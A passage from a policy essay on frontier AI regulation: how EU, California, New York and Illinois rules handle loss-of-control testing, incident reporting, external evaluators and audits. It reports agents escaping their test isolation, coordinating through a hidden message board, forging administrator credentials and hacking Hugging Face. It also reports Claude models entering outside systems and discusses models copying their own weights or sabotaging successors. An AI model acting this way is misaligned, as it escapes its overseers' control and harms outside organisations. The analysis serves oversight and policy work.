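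Legal enforcement gives developers another reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy confirms that Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI likewise names its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its SB 53 framework. The loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework have no equivalent of the requirement that caused the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Separate documents let a company keep ambitious voluntary goals that it might otherwise drop for legal reasons, but they also leave the state with fewer commitments to enforce.

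### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and rated its misalignment risk "low".

OpenAI's decision is evidence that a developer will sometimes withhold a model because of its propensities, even when the developer's published tiers measure only capabilities. OpenAI's governance framework lets the company withhold any model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable. But the loss-of-control tiers don't specify how often a model may exceed its authorised scope, so outsiders couldn't have used them to predict the decision and can't use them to work out how much a revised model would have to improve.

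Anthropic rates the risk as "low", but its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't attach a probability to that word. The company could give this rating because the model can't sabotage important work unnoticed, because its monitoring would catch the sabotage, or because the model is unlikely to try. The policy lets Anthropic combine all three arguments, so outsiders can't tell from the rating alone what evidence it depends on.

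GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse than Opus 5.5, so the different outcomes don't show that either company was more cautious. To compare the two decisions, an outsider would need results from the same tests and a common limit, and the frameworks provide neither.

### Who should write the criteria

Gallagher says that Dean Ball, who proposed regulating companies by their research spending, defends letting developers write their own criteria because the technology is changing so fast. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details but thinks the companies shouldn't either. In American financial auditing, for example, an independent board writes the accounting standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar division of labour for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and competing licensed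 bodies would work out how to achieve them.

Anthropic also thinks third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Accounting standards cover transactions that accountants can inspect, but a body writing standards for loss of control would have to rely on the same immature tests as the developers, and it might choose a bad limit. Its main advantage would be that it wouldn't lose money when a model failed the tests.

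A regulator could let developers choose the limits but reduce their discretion by requiring each one to state, before testing, which results would stop a release and what it will assume if a test is inconclusive. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to decide how to treat uncertainty about long-range autonomy before it knew whether GPT-5.3-Codex would need the safeguards.

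## Loss of control before release and the duty to report incidents

Release is a sensible checkpoint for misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it. But it comes late for loss of control, where the model itself causes the harm, because developers connect the model to real computers long before customers can use it. They let it run code during training, test its hacking ability with the safeguards switched off, and may use it to write their own software.

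Accidents have already happened at these stages. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent tried to break through network restrictions to get files it needed. Anthropic, apparently prompted by the attack, reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the company found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the production systems of outside organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access. Most of the runs presumably offered no such opportunity, so the low number is weak evidence of how often Claude would use one.

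A model may also have fewer safeguards before release than after. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but the tests ran without them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also say the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their research.

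### What EU law covers before release

The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The duties in Article 55 begin when the provider places the model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A developer that trains a very capable model and keeps it in the laboratory may therefore have no duty under Article 55 to assess it.

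The European Commission counts even an unreleased model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would probably include a model that decides which European customers lose their accounts, but probably not one that ten researchers use for experiments.

A model that writes most of the code for its successor is a harder case. It contributes to a future product, but the developer could argue that it isn't essential to any product on sale today. This is also among the most important uses for loss of control, because the model could sabotage its successor. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

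The Code of Practice also covers development before release. For instance, a signatory may schedule its lighter evaluations for when more people get access to the model or when the model gains new tools. A worrying result should lead to a broader, deeper or full assessment. The Code's glossary lists AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

But the Code requires the provider to complete the full assessment before placing the model on the market, so it sets no deadline for a model that the provider never intends to release.

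### What California requires for internal use

SB 53 deals with internal use mainly by requiring a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company reviews assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, and how it manages risks from internal use, such as a model circumventing oversight. The law doesn't define extensive use. A thousand engineers using a model every day would surely qualify, but a few researchers running a thousand agents overnight might not. The requirement on managing risks isn't limited to extensive use, so it should cover the researchers' agents too.

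The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. A developer that has made no such assessment has no summary to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to assessments gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

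The office must let only staff with a specific need see these summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. In AGORA's copy of the statute, officials may forward incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but the provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions because these summaries are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

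### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report "critical safety incidents". It recognises four kinds:

| Event | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
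| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The loss-of-control branch covers an escape that injures one person, but not one that causes $900 million of property damage and injures nobody. That damage would also fall short of the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk, so the developer would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived the developer in the way the fourth branch describes.

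In California, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses imminent danger to people. On its reporting form, the Office of Emergency Services asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically but allow only 72 hours to report them.

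In the EU, Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It doesn't list cyberattacks as a separate category. The Code does, and it sets these deadlines for a signatory's first report:

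| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The period for reporting an incident starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report, including a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

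These definitions can lead to opposite results. Suppose an agent copies its own weights onto rented machines, and engineers delete the copies the same afternoon. The Code would require the provider to report this within five days if the breach was serious, while SB 53 wouldn't require a report unless somebody was hurt or the model had used deception.

Neither set of rules creates a general duty to report near misses, meaning events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. Under the Code, a signatory includes information on near misses in its report on a serious incident if the two seem connected, but it makes that report after the serious incident has happened.

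### The Hugging Face attack

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe the attack as the first confirmed public case in which AI models broke into an outside organisation's systems entirely on their own. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Its technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
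|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for one another through a shared software service. By 26 May some have reached the internet, and around then an internal team notices disallowed access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the shared service, and take it offline. |
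| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

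Two models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller role. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and others read protected data. OpenAI says none of this was intended and that the agents were trying to solve their evaluation tasks.

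OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, for an outside analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page report focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to carry out the attack together. OpenAI limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July, so the evidence on the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The company concedes that some of those warnings could have triggered an earlier response.

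### Whether California required a report

Nobody is known to have been injured, and the financial harm appears to have been limited, so the three branches of SB 53 that require harm don't apply. Arnold and Llerena go through the conditions of the remaining branch, deception, and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

In July, it was unclear whether the agents had used deceptive techniques, because the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report makes deception easier to argue. The agents forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's systems accepted as genuine, and a forged credential is a false statement of identity used to defeat a control. OpenAI could reply that the agents fooled software and never tried to mislead its staff. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so a court could accept either view.

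The evaluation exception probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI. The statute excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking within an isolated environment. KQED overstates the exception when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could raise the potential harm, and that this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But OpenAI itself wrote that the attack demonstrated "a critical shift in the security landscape", and the statute includes unsupervised cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. I think the state would have had a reasonable but far from certain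 case.

If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. The state could also argue that OpenAI discovered the incident on 5 July, when staff found that the agents had administrator control. The report would then have been due by 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. This argument is weaker because staff may not have known enough on 5 July to recognise a critical safety incident.

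Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a developer must know whether an incident involved deception or increased risk before it has to report the incident. Often only an investigation can determine this, and reports are supposed to help start investigations.

### Whether the EU required a report

The case against a duty to report is strongest for the internal research model. OpenAI was still testing the model, had neither released it nor planned to, and gave access to only a small number of staff. Even under the Commission's broad reading of internal use, it is hard to see how the model was essential to a service for customers. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the research exemption places testing outside the Act's scope.

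However, a Commission official says the Act may apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx. This view makes sense as policy, because the exclusion is easiest to justify while research stays in the laboratory. The exception for testing in real-world conditions might also support it, but that phrase seems to fit planned trials better than accidental escapes.

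The Commission has a better argument with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided the model was on the EU market by then, as it appears to have been. OpenAI stresses that the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards, unlike the commercial version. Under the Code, though, a "model" covers all versions that together create its systemic risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards. The Code, which OpenAI signed, also calls for incident reporting throughout a model's lifecycle. On this reading, the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model, and OpenAI had to report it by 25 July.

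Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. For example, one argument that this incident was reportable is that a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved. That argument would not apply if the internal research model, which did most of the damage, had acted alone.

The timing also favoured OpenAI. The Commission had promised not to treat signatories as breaking the Code if they hadn't fully implemented it during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it with fines.

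### What OpenAI reported

The table separates the likely legal duties, which are partly inference, from what is publicly known. The dates count from 20 July.

| Recipient | Duty under SB 53 or the EU rules | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | A report by 4 August, if the deception branch applied | No report has become public |
| EU AI Office | A first report by 25 July, if the incident was covered | OpenAI informed the Commission before going public |
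| Hugging Face | None | OpenAI informed it on 20 July |
| The public | None | OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August |

California law keeps incident reports out of public records, so the absence of a public report doesn't show that OpenAI failed to file one. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but didn't name the Office of Emergency Services.

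European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI did so early enough to meet a five-day deadline. But a private briefing isn't necessarily a formal incident report, which under the Code must cover matters such as the resulting harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The Commission later asked both companies for more information.

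OpenAI's practice has varied in other cases. It filed an incident report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki, The Next Web reports. It hadn't filed one for a separate incident, known as "RubyGems", when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv says the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

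Even with a clearer definition, developers could still miss incidents. Outside researchers discovered the wiki incident, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Since the deadlines run from discovery or awareness, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one that notices the problem immediately.

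### The warnings that came before the attack

Alerting a regulator would have been most useful before 11 July, but neither California's nor the EU's rules clearly required OpenAI to report what it had seen by then. California's reporting duty might not have applied because the May events had injured nobody and it would have been hard to show that they demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the EU, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, but only if the Act covered the models that caused it.

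OpenAI could have assessed the May events as a risk from internal use and described them in its next summary to California. If it was sending summaries at the end of each quarter, the state might have learned of them by early July. But SB 53 largely lets the developer decide what to assess, and according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

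Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody is harmed. They would limit the burden by allowing periodic and aggregated reports for less urgent cases. But developers deliberately provoke misbehaviour in tests, so a duty to report all of it would make the important cases hard to find.

A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent reaches a system outside the boundary the developer set for the test. Misbehaviour inside the boundary wouldn't count, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent was being deceptive. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had an incident to report on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report would have given a regulator the chance to ask whether OpenAI should resume its tests. It wouldn't have stopped the attack by itself, since OpenAI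 resumed the tests in July even though it had found a serious breach two days earlier.

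## Who checks the assessment and what follows a failure

Under all these laws, developers assess their own models, and they may lose money if they find a problem. The EU Code therefore requires signatories to use outside testers in most cases, and the European Commission can test a model itself or order it off the market. The American states rely mainly on penalties for broken promises and, in Illinois, on audits.

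### External evaluators under the Code

A signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk. Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the independent evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and procedures for keeping information secure. They must also agree to confidentiality if they need to see commercial secrets.

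The provider must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, by the same standard as for its internal testers. But the Code requires it to share relevant training data and earlier test results, and to give access to the model's internal activity, only "as appropriate". A provider could let evaluators only send prompts and read answers, then argue that this was adequate. That would be hard to defend for loss of control, because the evaluators couldn't look for evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in what the model writes.

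The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. Otherwise it might train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and that model could learn to recognise the tests.

The Code lets a provider go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, which Model B's provider might claim if it never measured how often the model tries to escape. The second is when the provider searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much to allow.

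The exception for a failed search for qualified evaluators could easily apply to loss of control. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's own team. A provider that offers poor terms will find fewer of them willing to do the work.

External evaluators test the model, but the provider chooses them and makes the final decision, even if they find serious problems or can't reach a conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason not to upset its client. The Code offers some protection by requiring the Model Report to include all results that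 help in understanding the risks, so an unfavourable external result should reach the AI Office.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 through the AI Office. Christoph describes three powers of increasing severity:

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documentation, Model Reports and other evidence | To check whether a provider is meeting its duties |
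| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary | If the information is insufficient, or after an alert from the scientific panel |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If it finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |

The scientific panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A regulation in force since 10 August covers practical details such as how providers must give access to a model and how they can respond to preliminary findings before any fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

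Before evaluating a model or requesting measures, the Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, Model B's provider might promise to retrain the model and repeat the tests before selling it again. Such a commitment would probably reduce the risk sooner than a long dispute over a fine.

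The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same limits. The 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Suppose that larger provider would lose €200 million by delaying a model for better tests. If it cared only about money, the maximum fine would persuade it to delay only if the chance of having to pay was above about 13%:

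200 million ÷ 1.5 billion ≈ 0.13

A large fine does little to improve an assessment unless the AI Office is reasonably likely to discover that the assessment was poor. The Commission might impose less than the maximum fine, in which case the chance of discovery would have to be higher to have the same effect.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so the earlier date is more plausible. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, covering security, external evaluations and monitoring models after release. A separate set of requests, about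 copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Among other things, the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

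On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk adds that the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

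The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained the new questions by saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). An information request can't solve that last problem, because a provider can't hand over information it doesn't have.

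All the companies had answered the August requests by then, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Virkkunen said the office could also open investigations, which suggests that the inquiry Euronews described hadn't yet become a formal proceeding. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted in October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction. No sanction or compulsory model evaluation has become public since.

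Four months without a fine isn't unusual. Christoph notes that the European Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's duties taking effect for large platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission also calls informal technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice". Still, a poor loss-of-control test can cause harm well before a year of dialogue ends. Uuk summarises an open letter that asks the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

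### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The experts who chaired the Code's drafting asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the AI Act as a whole. In May 2026, Christoph still described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small but gave no headcount, so it isn't clear how far short of 100 it is. He cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

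A rough calculation shows why even 100 might not be many. Suppose 15 providers each release three systemic-risk models a year, and testing one model for one risk takes five people 20 business days. Testing every model for loss of control alone would take:

15 × 3 × 5 × 20 = 4,500 working days

At 220 working days a year, that is about 20 full-time staff. Testing for the four risks that the Code always requires would take about 82, leaving 18 people for everything else, including Model Reports and incidents. A smaller unit would have to choose which models to test and rely on developers and their evaluators for the rest.

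The Commission is trying to depend less on providers' claims. It is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission has also launched a whistleblower tool, which could be an inexpensive way to learn of tests that companies ran but didn't report.

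### Penalties and audits in the states

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53, which apply only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Several violations could cost more, and bad publicity might cost more still, but the penalty alone is unlikely to make such a company delay a valuable model. SB 53 also doesn't authorise the state to test a model or remove it from the market.

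Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditors can compare a company's records with its framework, which could make the kind of case the Attorney General brings easier to prove. But developers now release models every few months, so a company could release a model and replace it before the next audit.

California's Legislature removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53. Two measures from 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern the auditors. As originally drafted, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and would have given some legal protection to developers that chose certification. Such rules could make auditors more trustworthy, but neither draft required a frontier developer to hire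 one.

An audit of a company's compliance also doesn't establish that its model is safe. The developer described earlier has a framework that promises a test of 20 blocked tasks and passes a model that makes no more than one escape attempt. Model B, which tries to escape in 2% of such tasks, would pass 94% of the time. If the developer ran all 20 tasks and reported the results accurately, an Illinois auditor could give it a clean audit. An external evaluator under the Code could instead run 3,000 tasks and, at the same 2% rate, would see about 60 escape attempts, provided the model behaved as it does in real use.

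| | Did the developer keep its promises? | Was the test good enough? | Is the model safe enough to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Checks every year | Can comment, but has no clear basis for finding a violation | Doesn't decide |
| External evaluator under the Code | Not its main task | Can run a better test | Can give evidence, but the provider decides |
| AI Office | Can check | Can object under Article 55 | Can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
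| California's Attorney General | Can sue | Can object mainly to misleading claims about the test | Can't decide under SB 53 |

A clean audit could make matters worse if customers or politicians mistook it for evidence that the model was safe. Auditors could reduce this risk by stating how little a test like the 20-task one can show, even when the developer ran it as promised.

### Federal pre-emption

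Congress could pre-empt the state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them, but it had passed none of the frontier AI bills that Tam surveyed in November. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. SB 53 therefore appears to remain in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect in January.

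In November, the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that voters seem to want action on AI, but the form of that action is still unclear. It adds that states may move faster than Congress.

The effect of a federal law would depend on whether it set a minimum or a maximum for state requirements. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing their duties, developers would lose their main US legal duties to assess loss of control, and Illinois's audits would be cancelled before the first one took place. Companies would still have to assess the systemic-risk models they sell in the EU. A federal minimum would leave the audits in place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a minimum that states may exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην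 εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### The pledges on embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Anthropic already works with such evaluators, according to InfoCom. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would embed outside evaluators in frontier laboratories (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

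Embedded evaluators could see much more than those who receive a finished model for 20 business days. They might notice that a provider had changed a model's rewards, or that agents had reached the internet during training. METR has argued that outsiders need this kind of access to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in May 2026 might have recognised the importance of the early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. But the company could still have ignored the evaluator's advice, and a confidentiality agreement might have kept them from telling anyone else.

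Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. A paper she co-wrote also warns of capture, in which evaluators come to serve the companies they check. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Evaluators would be more independent if the company couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome finding and they could report it directly to a regulator.

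Amodei's legislative proposal of 30 November goes further than the pledges. It would give evaluators "employee-like access", require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and let the government block models it judges unsafe (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. Amodei argues that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

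Unlike the pledges, the proposal would take the final decision about a dangerous model away from its developer. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, for example, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Even such a ban would require testing whether a model had become that powerful, and the testing couldn't rely only on the model's developer.
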